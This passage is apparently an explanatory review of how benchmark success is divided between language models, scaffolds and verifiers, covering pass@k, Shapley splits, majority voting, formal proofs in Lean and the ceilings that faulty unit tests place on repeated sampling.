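|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
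| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Changing the scaffold changed Opus's score by 28 points, or by 14 if the faulty attempts count as wrong answers. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. That was wrong on these questions, where Opus's score changed the most.

The 28-point difference can't be credited to the rater alone, because ReAct also had different tools, with another kind of web browser and no text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore reflects both the tools and the scaffold's structure. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools, and only one had a rater. Opus's scores on these two differed by about 1 point, while Haiku scored 26 points higher with the rater and Gemini scored 11 points lower. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verification, because the planner in the scaffold with the rater could also revise its plan.

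Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, seem to find the opposite. They used the Corral framework to run GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times, in two scaffolds and across eight scientific domains. The tasks ranged from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. In their statistical model of success, the language models' reasoning ability, estimated from separate sets of questions, accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variance, and the scaffold for 1.5 percent.

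This is partly because the two scaffolds were very similar. One was ReAct, where the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text. The other used structured tool calls, which the provider's software extracts from the output. According to Ríos-García and colleagues, they differ only in how the agent expresses its actions. Neither added a separate verifier, so we can learn little from the 1.5 percent about how much a verifier contributes.

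An average effect can also hide large differences between particular models. On one task, building surfaces for catalysis simulations, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0 percent with ReAct and 100 percent with structured calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100 percent with both. The statistical model has a term for the scaffold's average effect but none for how well a scaffold suits a particular language model. The decomposition is also "not uniquely determined", according to the study's appendix. Across eight versions of the analysis, the language model's share ranged from 31 to 46 percent, but the combined share of the scaffold and two other minor factors was always below 4 percent.

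The two studies also report different quantities. The 28-point gap is the largest effect on one model, while 1.5 percent is a share of the variance across all models and tasks. Applying the decomposition above to Starace's results for the harder questions makes the studies easier to compare. In this calculation, the interaction includes rerun noise.

| Results included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
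|---|---|---|---|
| All five models, faulty attempts counted as wrong | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| All five models, faulty attempts left out | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Without Haiku, faulty attempts left out | 24% | 54% | 22% |

So the scaffold explains only 4 percent of the variation in the same experiment that has the 28-point gap. Removing Haiku, the weakest model, makes the scaffold the largest factor, although nothing about the other four models has changed. A factor's share of the variance depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. The models' share is high if they chose very unequal models, and the same holds for scaffolds.

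This helps to explain why other comparisons disagree. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the range of model effects across its benchmarks is 5.2 times the range of harness effects. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, changing the harness gained 11 points and changing the model gained 5 to 6, but one of those model changes was between two sizes of the same model. Public leaderboards are even harder to interpret. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 53 percent of the variance in ability on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to the model, 38 percent to the scaffold and 9 percent to the pairing. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so the data can't reliably separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

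Small gaps may also be noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that most earlier studies ran each combination only once or twice, so it's unclear how much of a 5- or 7-point gap is run-to-run variation.

### What else a scaffold contributes

A scaffold can greatly raise a model's score without a verifier. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tested one model in two harnesses on unfamiliar games without instructions. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. At the highest reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 98.6 percent in the other. At low effort, it scored 17.5 and 98.0 percent. The difference came from how the harnesses handled memory, and no verifier selected good attempts.

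A scaffold can even contain part of the solution. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, to use on questions about what characters in a story believe or want. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. Most of the gain came from ordinary code that took over reasoning the model did unreliably, sorted questions by type, and enforced the answer format. It would therefore be misleading to say that the harness revealed an ability GPT-5.4-mini already had.

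To measure the verifier's contribution, researchers have to change only the verifier. *Variation in Verification* (2025) separately varied the model that writes answers (the generator) and the model that checks them (the verifier). With the verifier fixed, weak generators nearly matched stronger ones on mathematics after verification. A strong verifier's advantage over a weak one shrank when the generator was strong, and on the easiest and hardest problems. A verifier therefore doesn't add a fixed amount to every model's score.

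### Dividing a joint score

Suppose someone still wants to say how many points belong to the model and how many to the verifier. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides a joint result by adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each part adds. Let v be the score that a set of parts achieves. With a model M and a verifier V, there are only two orders, so

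model's share = ½[v(M) − v(nothing)] + ½[v(M and V) − v(V)]

verifier's share = ½[v(V) − v(nothing)] + ½[v(M and V) − v(M)]

A model that solves every problem with probability p = 0.01 per sample scores 1 percent alone. The verifier alone scores 0, because it can only accept or reject answers and has none to judge. Together, with 100 samples per problem, they score 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4 percent. If the model is added first, it contributes 1 point and the verifier contributes 62.4. If the verifier is added first, it contributes nothing and the model contributes all 63.4. Averaged over the two orders, the model contributes 32.2 points and the verifier 31.2.

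| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1% | 50% |
| Verifier alone | 0% | 0% |
| Both, with 100 samples | 63.4% | about 100% |
| Model's Shapley share | 32.2 points | 75 points |
| Verifier's Shapley share | 31.2 points | 25 points |

These figures are illustrative, not measured. The formula sensibly gives more credit to a model that is right half the time than to one that is right 1 percent of the time. But it can never give the verifier more than half, however bad the model is, because the verifier scores nothing alone. Given unlimited time, a program that types at random and an oracle verifier will together score 100 percent. The formula gives the random typing 50 points, although its contribution is zero when measured in bits against a baseline of random text.

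The split also depends on what we count as a part. In the example with p = 0.01, we credited the verifier with both the 100 attempts and the checking. If we count drawing 100 samples instead of one as a separate third part, the model gets 21.8 points, and the verifier and the repeated sampling get 20.8 each. This cuts the verifier's credit by a third, although the system hasn't changed.

Another choice is what to put in place of a missing part. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Shapley values to compare the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules of AI agents. An agent can't run without some of these, so they ran a "missing" module on a small default model, Llama3-8B, instead of removing it. Similarly, we could replace the missing model in our example with a weaker one that has p = 0.001. The weaker model scores 0.1 percent alone and 9.5 percent with the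 verifier. The better model now gets 27.4 points of the improvement and the verifier 35.9, so the verifier's share of the credit rises from slightly less than half to more than half.

Shapley values from real experiments vary in the same way. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), Ming Liu tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components, including a reflection prompt that asks the model to evaluate its own work after each step. Scores ran from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, reflection had a Shapley value of 0.004 on questions that require looking up several facts and 0.065 on school mathematics. In a single run on the lookup questions, adding reflection to tool use lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 0.072 and raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score by the same amount.

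None of these splits explains how the system succeeded. In the example with p = 0.01, 62.4 of the 63.4 points require both parts, and the formula divides those points equally between them by convention. The split would be the same whether the model's rare correct answers were lucky guesses or careful proofs. We also can't predict from the split how the system will do with 1,000 samples, or with a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers. That requires the model's success rate on each problem, the number of attempts and the verifier's error rates.

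## Answer keys in testing and verifiers in use

At pass@1, the model gives one answer and the evaluator uses the answer key only to score it, so a user without the key would get the same answer. At pass@k, the model gives k answers and the evaluator also uses the key to find a correct one among them. A user without the key would have k candidates and no way to tell which is right.

Picking a candidate at random is no better than drawing a single sample, because either is correct with probability p. On the 3-in-1,000 problem, a user who draws 1,000 samples and picks one at random has a 0.3 percent chance of being right, although pass@1,000 is 95 percent.

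### The missing key

The objection to crediting a model with its pass@k score runs as follows.

1. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct.
2. Someone who wants the problem solved needs one answer, so a correct sample helps only if that person can pick it out.
3. On a benchmark, the evaluator picks it out by comparing the samples with the answer key.
4. Someone who needs the model's help has no key, and nothing else that does the same job.
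5. So pass@k describes what the model and the key achieve together, which is more than the model achieves alone.

Yue and colleagues can accept most of this, because they meant pass@k to show which problems a model can solve at all, not how useful it is. The answer key doesn't affect which problems the model can solve, since a valid proof in the 700th sample is valid even if no one notices it, and the evaluator consults the key only after the model has written its samples.

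The answer key is also available during training. RLVR uses problems with known answers, so a correct sample earns a reward and shifts the weights even if no user could have picked it out. Pass@k is therefore close to the right measure of whether a base model can learn from a set of problems.

The reply works, but it limits what can be concluded from a high pass@k. Yue and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B model that fell behind its base model at k = 256. Someone without an answer key who draws 256 samples and picks one at random will be right 10.2 percent of the time with the base model and 28.3 percent with the trained one. To benefit from the base model's lead at k = 256, this person would need a way to select correct samples.

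Step 4 is the weakest part of the objection. It holds for a typical AIME problem, but many other tasks have verifiers that work without the answer.

### Verifiers that don't need the answer

| Kind of verifier | What it requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The correct answer to this particular problem | The list of AIME answers |
| Checking procedure | An exact definition of a correct answer | A proof checker, an exhaustive simulation, running a program |
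| Fallible judge | Only the problem and a candidate answer | A reward model (a neural network trained to score answers), a language model asked for a verdict, a human reader |

Each problem needs its own answer key, and someone has to solve the problem before the key can be written. A checking procedure covers a class of problems, including ones that nobody has solved. For example, one can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors, or an integral by differentiating it. Solutions to the letter-unscrambling problem that Codex solved once in 200 samples can be checked in much the same way. Anyone who has the scrambling function can scramble random text, run a candidate program on it and see whether the original text comes back.

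The method of checking answers affects how credit should be divided between the model and the rest of the system. An answer key contains the solution, while a proof checker contains only rules of logic, which are the same for every theorem. If a proof checker finds one valid proof among 1,000 attempts, the system needed the checker to find it, but the checker supplied no knowledge of that theorem. A fallible judge may have a lot of knowledge about the subject, which makes it hard to tell how much of the answer came from the judge.

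Unit tests can be a checking procedure or an answer key, depending on where they come from. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 250 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which used stronger models, fixed 43 percent. But SWE-bench takes its decisive tests from the human-written change that fixed each bug, so someone had already solved the problem. The tests only graded the single attempts behind the 43 percent result, while for the 56 percent result they also picked out a successful attempt from the 250. A developer with a new bug would have to write a test first, and the gain from more attempts would depend on how good that test was.

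### An exact verifier in use

In *QEncodeBench*, Che, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a task where users could run the exact verifier themselves. They gave language models constraint problems, such as coloring the points of a network so that connected points differ, and asked for a phase oracle, the quantum circuit that Grover's search algorithm needs to mark the solutions. The circuit must give every assignment that satisfies the constraints the opposite sign from every assignment that doesn't, and it must return any helper qubits (units of quantum memory) to their starting state.

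The verifier simulates the circuit on every assignment and compares the signs with the constraints. The problems use at most 12 qubits, not counting helpers, so there are at most 2^12, or 4,096, assignments to try. The verifier doesn't need a known correct circuit, because ordinary code can check whether an assignment satisfies the constraints.

With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 48.9 percent of 126 problems in one attempt and 73.0 percent in three. Che and colleagues point out that this pass@3 score is also the success rate for a user who samples three circuits and runs the verifier on them.

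Exact verification becomes harder as circuits grow, because each extra qubit doubles the number of assignments, to more than a billion at 30 qubits. The verifier also needs a formal specification of the constraints, which the prompt contains. Che and colleagues acknowledge that someone could write a parser and a compiler to turn this specification into a correct circuit without a language model. The precise definition that partly explains why the task is easy to verify also lets ordinary software solve it.

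Besides selecting among attempts, an exact verifier can guide repairs. In one experiment, the model received examples of assignments its circuit got wrong and had up to two chances to repair it. This solved 59.5 percent of the problems, fewer than three independent attempts did. Checking parts separately worked much better. The model wrote one piece of circuit per constraint, the verifier tested each piece, the model repaired the failures, and ordinary code joined the pieces. A single attempt with this method solved 93.1 percent. When the model had to join the verified pieces itself, it solved only 25.3 percent of a 54-problem subset, compared with 48.1 percent when it wrote whole circuits. The 93.1 percent therefore depends heavily on the software around the model, and the model's pass@k on whole circuits would not have predicted it.

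### Majority voting

For most competition problems, a user has no answer key or checking procedure. Majority voting requires neither, since it returns the most common final answer. It works when errors are scattered, because the correct answer can then win with a small share of the votes.

Suppose 4 percent of a model's samples give the correct answer, 22 percent give one particular wrong answer, and the rest are spread thinly over many others. With 100 samples, the chance that at least one is correct is

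1 − 0.96^100 = 98.3 percent

On average, though, the correct answer gets 4 votes and the popular wrong answer gets 22. The correct answer has less than a one in a thousand chance of even tying. Voting therefore does worse than a single sample, which would be right 4 percent of the time. Drawing more samples moves pass@k closer to 100 percent and voting accuracy closer to zero.

If the correct answer were instead the one that appeared in 22 percent of the samples, and no other answer came close, voting would raise accuracy from 22 percent to nearly 100. With enough samples, the voting score is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Such a success is easy to credit to the model and its sampler, since nothing else helped choose the answer.

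Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. It works for integers and multiple-choice letters, but two correct proofs rarely match word for word.

### Coverage without selection

Brown and colleagues showed how far pass@k, which they call coverage, can exceed the accuracy of answers selected without the key. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems. They compared three selection methods: majority voting, taking the sample with the highest score from a reward model, and voting weighted by those scores. The accuracy of all three leveled off at around 100 samples.

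| | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@k | 82.9% | 98.4% |
| Selection method that improved most | 40.5% | 41.4% |
| Selection gap | 42.4 points | 57.0 points |

The selection gap is pass@k minus the accuracy that a selection method reaches. It widened because the extra samples mostly helped on problems where correct answers are very rare. If each sample has a 0.001 probability of being correct, the chance of at least one correct sample rises from about 10 percent with 100 samples to almost 100 percent with 10,000. But the correct answer then gets only about 10 of the 10,000 votes, so voting will select a wrong answer if one gets more.

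Weighting the votes helps only if the reward model scores correct answers much higher than wrong ones. In the example where 4 percent of samples are correct and 22 percent give the popular wrong answer, the correct samples would need an average score more than 5.5 times that of the wrong answer to win the vote.

To check whether the rare correct samples were recognizable, Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and found valid reasoning in over 90 percent of them. On the five hardest problems, where at most a tenth of the samples were correct, the reasoning was valid in 11 of 15 cases and invalid in one. The other three cases came from a problem whose answer key was wrong. Brown and colleagues note that the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the key's answer to that problem in 10,000 attempts. An answer key is therefore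 an oracle verifier only if it has no errors.

On GSM8K, a better verifier could therefore have found sound reasoning among the samples. This is less certain for the harder MATH problems at 10,000 samples. Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, reached a correct answer on 0.27 percent of problems with one sample and on 57 percent with 10,000. It is hard to believe that such a small model reasoned its way to over half of the answers, so some of the selection gap on MATH probably consists of lucky guesses, which a check of the reasoning should reject.

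### Combining weak verifiers

Selection has improved a lot since these 2024 results. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 reward models and language-model judges in a system called Weaver. It turns each verifier's scores into votes to accept or reject, and discards verifiers that accept or reject nearly everything when the mix of correct and wrong samples doesn't justify it. It then weights the remaining votes by each verifier's estimated accuracy and returns the sample most likely to be correct.

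A small example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a fifth of the samples are correct, so the odds that any one sample is correct are 1 to 4. Verifier A accepts 90 percent of correct samples and 10 percent of wrong ones. Verifiers B and C each accept 60 percent of correct samples and 40 percent of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, each vote multiplies the odds by how much likelier that vote is for a correct sample than for a wrong one:

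accepted by A only: ¼ × (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 1, a 50 percent chance of being correct

accepted by B and C only: ¼ × (0.1/0.9) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) = 1/16, a 6 percent chance

A plain count of votes would choose the sample that B and C accepted, which is very probably wrong.

Weaver estimates how accurate the verifiers are from how often they agree. Let π be the share of samples that are correct, and let a and b be the rates at which a verifier accepts correct and wrong samples. If the errors of verifiers i and j are independent, the rate at which both accept a sample exceeds the product of their separate acceptance rates by

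π(1 − π)(aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ)

In the example, this excess is 2.56 percentage points for A and B but only 0.64 for C and B. The ratio is 4, so A separates correct from wrong samples four times as well as C does (a − b is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for C). We can calculate this ratio without knowing which samples are correct. But if several verifiers tend to accept the same kind of wrong answer, they will agree often and get too much weight, because the method can't distinguish accuracy from shared mistakes.

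The table gives Weaver's results when it chooses among 100 samples. The 70-billion-parameter model is Llama 3.3 and the 8-billion-parameter one is Llama 3.1. The averages cover MATH500, GPQA-Diamond and two versions of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

| Generator and benchmark | Majority vote | Weaver | Pass@100 | Remaining selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, average | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 4.2 points |
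| 70B, MATH500 | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 5.2 points |
| 70B, GPQA-Diamond | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 8.9 points |
| 8B, average | 57.2% | 70.0% | 97.4% | 27.4 points |
| 8B, MATH500 | 69.0% | 80.0% | 99.2% | 19.2 points |
| 8B, GPQA-Diamond | 30.5% | 47.1% | 95.2% | 48.1 points |

For the larger model, Weaver cut the average selection gap from 19.7 points under majority voting to 4.2. For the smaller model, with verifiers no larger than 8 billion parameters, it cut the gap from 40.2 points to 27.4.

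The smaller model has the higher pass@100, likely because of guessing rather than greater ability. All the benchmarks except MATH500 are multiple-choice, and the smaller model's answers probably vary more, so its 100 samples are more likely to include the correct option by chance.

Multiple-choice questions also make it hard to tell whether Weaver's gains come from the generator or the verifiers. If the samples for a four-option question include all four options, choosing the right sample is the same task as answering the question. The verifiers may then be supplying most of the knowledge, while the generator does little more than list the options. Running the same verifiers on the four options without Llama's samples would show how much the generator adds. MATH500 is better evidence that a system can recognize a model's correct work, because its answers are open-ended. Weaver closed two-thirds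 of the larger model's gap on that benchmark.

Weaver also uses an answer key for a few questions, to estimate how many samples are correct and to set the thresholds for accepting one. With a fixed threshold instead, the larger model averaged 79.0 percent. It averaged 84.5 percent with labels for 1 percent of the questions and 87.5 percent with labels for 5 percent. So more than half of the improvement over majority voting depended on having a few of the answers.

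Rare correct answers are still a problem. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver has trouble with AIMO 2024, a set of harder competition problems. On 72 percent of these problems, at most a tenth of the 8-billion-parameter model's samples were correct.

### What a formal proof certifies

A proof checker needs no labeled answers. Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, includes a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the ones before. Lean is about as close to an oracle verifier as people have built, although researchers have recently found bugs in it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. A system can sample as many proofs as its compute allows and keep one that Lean accepts, even if nobody has proved the theorem before.

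Lean certifies only the formal statement, so someone has to check that it is the intended one. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* includes a theorem named "primes_are_odd", meant to state that every prime above 2 is odd. Its formal statement adds the assumption that the prime equals 4. Since 4 is not prime, the assumptions contradict each other and anything follows from them, so Lean accepts the proof even though the theorem is worthless.

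Repeated sampling increases this danger if the model writes the statement as well as the proof. Suppose 5 percent of a model's attempts misstate the theorem in a way that makes it trivial to prove, and 1 in 1,000 of the others contains a valid proof of the intended theorem. Then about 98 percent of the attempts that Lean accepts prove the wrong theorem. Settling the statement before sampling prevents this.

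Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a project to have Lean check a complete proof of the theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s. Humans wrote the one-line statement of the goal, and a team of Claude agents wrote the rest in eleven days. The result is about 13 million lines long, but nobody has to read them to know what they prove. According to The Next Web, a comparison program confirmed that the theorem matches the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library.

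Checking the statement took more work for the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. ETH is the hypothesis that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced AI-written proofs that ETH is false, with versions in Lean. Each proof gives an algorithm whose running time is 2 raised to a power of order n log log n/√(log n), and that power grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

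Nobody could have verified this by running the algorithm. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Only a proof can establish how it behaves on larger inputs.

OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than its paper does, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The slower time still refutes ETH, so the difference matters only to someone who needs the sharper bound. Szeider compared the Lean statement with the intended result and found it correct for the weaker bound.

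For Anthropic's proof, AI models compared the Lean version with the printed one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says", and it kept the file with the statement short so that people could read it. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers. An exact verifier therefore checked the long proof, and fallible judges checked whether it proves the right thing, which is a far smaller task than checking the whole proof by hand.

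It was still more work than reading one line, because a statement about running time has to define the computer. Both Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers give running times for a model of an ordinary computer. Novaknown reports that on November 6 an independent replicator, Carlos Toledo, described computer checks that connect the two, though some of the connecting steps are still in prose. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) shows how laborious such details can be. A textbook proof can assume that a computer combines two strings of bits quickly, but in Lean someone has to prove it from the definition of the machine. Readers also have to check that each such definition matches the intended meaning.

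## Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Lean very rarely accepts an invalid proof, but most verifiers are less strict. Unit tests run a program on a limited set of inputs, so a wrong program can pass every test. If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, called false positives, drawing more samples raises accuracy only up to a ceiling.

### The ceiling on resampling

Suppose each sample has a 0.02 chance of being correct and accepted, a 0.03 chance of being wrong and accepted, and a 0.95 chance of rejection. A system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer, then returns that answer. The probability that it is correct is

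0.02 / (0.02 + 0.03) = 0.4, or 40 percent

The number of earlier rejections doesn't change the chance that an accepted answer is correct, because each new sample has the same probabilities as the last. A stronger model that is right half the time on a single attempt without a verifier is therefore more accurate than this system with unlimited attempts.

If the number of samples is limited, the verifier may reject them all. Let a be the probability that a sample is correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of returning a correct answer after N samples is

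(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample. This chance approaches 1 as N grows, and a/s is the ceiling. The table applies the formula to the example, assuming the verifier accepts every correct answer.

| Samples | Verifier accepts something | Returned answer is correct | Pass@k with an oracle verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 2% |
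| 10 | 40% | 16% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 40% | 87% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 40% | about 100% |

With 10 samples, the faulty verifier costs only 2 points compared with an oracle, but with 1,000 it costs 60.

The ceiling is low even though this verifier rejects 97 percent of wrong answers. The model is wrong 98 percent of the time, so the wrong answers that the verifier accepts still outnumber the correct ones. For the ceiling to reach 90 percent, the verifier would have to accept only about 1 in 440 wrong answers.

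Selection still helps a lot here. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures a verifier's benefit as the ceiling minus the model's accuracy on one attempt, which is 38 points in this case. But the ceiling depends on the model as well as the verifier. With the same verifier and a model that is right half the time, the ceiling would be 97 percent. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to show that if a verifier accepts a fixed share of wrong answers, a larger share of the accepted answers will always be wrong when the model is weaker.

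A better selection rule can sometimes exceed the ceiling. Suppose the correct samples in the example all give the same answer, while the accepted wrong ones are split evenly among three answers. Given enough samples, a majority vote among the accepted answers would almost always pick the correct one.

Checking each answer more times is less dependable. Rerunning the same unit tests usually gives the same verdict, and language-model judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority verdict lowers the ceiling if it increases acceptances of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptances of right ones. This happened on those problems but not on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test.

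### Weak tests and weak models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex, and on MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. The original unit tests served as the verifier, and the more thorough test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ served as the ground truth. A program that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite counted as a false positive.

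One HumanEval problem, for example, asks for the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that returned them but cut off everything after the decimal point. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 samples per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They drew 1,000 on HumanEval for Command Light, a weak model that often wrote no passing program. From these samples they estimated each model's ceiling, which is its accuracy with unlimited resampling. Models with lower single-attempt accuracy had lower ceilings, and the relationship was close to linear. Some weaker models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could never reach that accuracy by resampling against these tests.

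Much of the effect came from coding problems with poor tests. For 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems analyzed and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the tests were wrong.

Weaker models probably have more false positives among their accepted programs because they write many more wrong programs, not because each wrong program is likelier to pass. Iyengar found that tests accept a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs, perhaps because its mistakes are subtler. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the problems less well and therefore write fragile programs, but the pattern follows from the Bayes argument without this assumption.

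### When wrong answers have a cost

So far, returning a wrong answer has counted the same as returning nothing. In practice it is often worse, since a hidden bug can do more harm than an admission of failure. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs 1, the average value of an accepted answer in the 40 percent example is

0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2

Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept something, which lowers the expected value toward −0.2, so the best number of attempts is zero. The system is worth using only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than two-thirds of the reward for a correct one.

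The ceiling also differs from problem to problem. It is 100 percent if the tests catch every mistake, and zero if the model can't solve the problem but some of its wrong programs pass. On a set of easy and hard problems, the system finishes most of the easy ones within an attempt or two, so later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. It treats 58 percent of the problems as easy, with an 87 percent chance of success per sample, and the rest as hard, with a 13 percent chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. This limits accuracy to 96 percent on easy problems and 37 percent on hard ones. The table shows the results when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the benefit of a correct one.

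| Maximum attempts | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 0.449 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 0.472 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 0.434 |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 0.432 |

Accuracy keeps rising with more attempts, but value peaks at two. Answers accepted on the first attempt are wrong 16 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those accepted on the third.

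Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real samples. They shuffled 200 samples per problem into 1,000 random orders and calculated the average reward for each number of attempts. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. Across their experiments, it was often below 10. But for the Code Llama and Command families, false positives increased more slowly with extra attempts, and the best number was much higher when the penalty was small. They could not explain the difference.

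### Correct answers that the verifier rejects

A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. Stroebl and colleagues consider false negatives less of a problem because the system can draw more samples. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the correct ones, the system needs about twice as many samples but can still reach 100 percent.

This reasoning fails if the verifier also accepts wrong answers. In the 40 percent example, if the verifier rejected half of the correct answers, a sample would have a 0.01 chance of being correct and accepted and a 0.03 chance of being wrong and accepted, so the ceiling would fall to 25 percent. More samples also don't help if the tests reject every correct answer the model is likely to write. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether this happens in practice.

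Brown and colleagues found two examples of unreliable tests in their experiments on repeated sampling. One was CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. For 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, the tests rejected some solutions already known to be correct. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that the problem statement rules out.

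The other example was SWE-bench Lite, where 11.3 percent of the problems had tests that could pass a patch on one run and fail it on another. Two of these problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. A patch that doesn't sort its output passes only when the order matches the expected one, and repeated sampling gives such patches many chances to pass by luck. Removing all the problems with inconsistent tests made little difference to Brown and colleagues' results, so this kind of luck does not explain the large gain from 250 attempts.

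There is now evidence that some tests reject nearly every correct solution. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, mostly tests that reject correct patches. One problem requires a function named "get_annotation", which its description never mentions. OpenAI had picked problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that such a sample can't show how common these flaws are in the whole benchmark.

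GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that was not in the description, and the model's chain of thought reproduced it from the software's later release notes. Passing such a problem may reflect memory more than programming ability.

### Credit for the verifier's mistakes

Many benchmarks use the same tests to select an answer and to score it, so every false positive counts as a success. In the 40 percent example, the score would be 99 percent after 100 samples, although only 40 percent of the returned answers would be correct. Treating that score as the model's ability would credit the model for wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the gaps they found if they had also used the original tests for scoring. Evaluators can avoid this problem by scoring the selected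 answers with a stricter verifier.

The problem also affects pass@k, and it gets worse as k grows. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's samples on some problem is a wrong program that passes the tests. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to pass@1 on that problem, but the chance of getting at least one such program in 1,024 samples is 64 percent.

Luck rarely produces a working program, but a nearly correct program can pass incomplete tests, and a base model with more varied errors has more chances to write one. Some of the base models' gains on code at large k could therefore be false positives, and how many depends on how thorough the tests are.

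Faulty verifiers can also distort training. If RLVR used the verifier in the 40 percent example, 60 percent of the rewards would go to wrong answers.

### Audits of newer benchmarks

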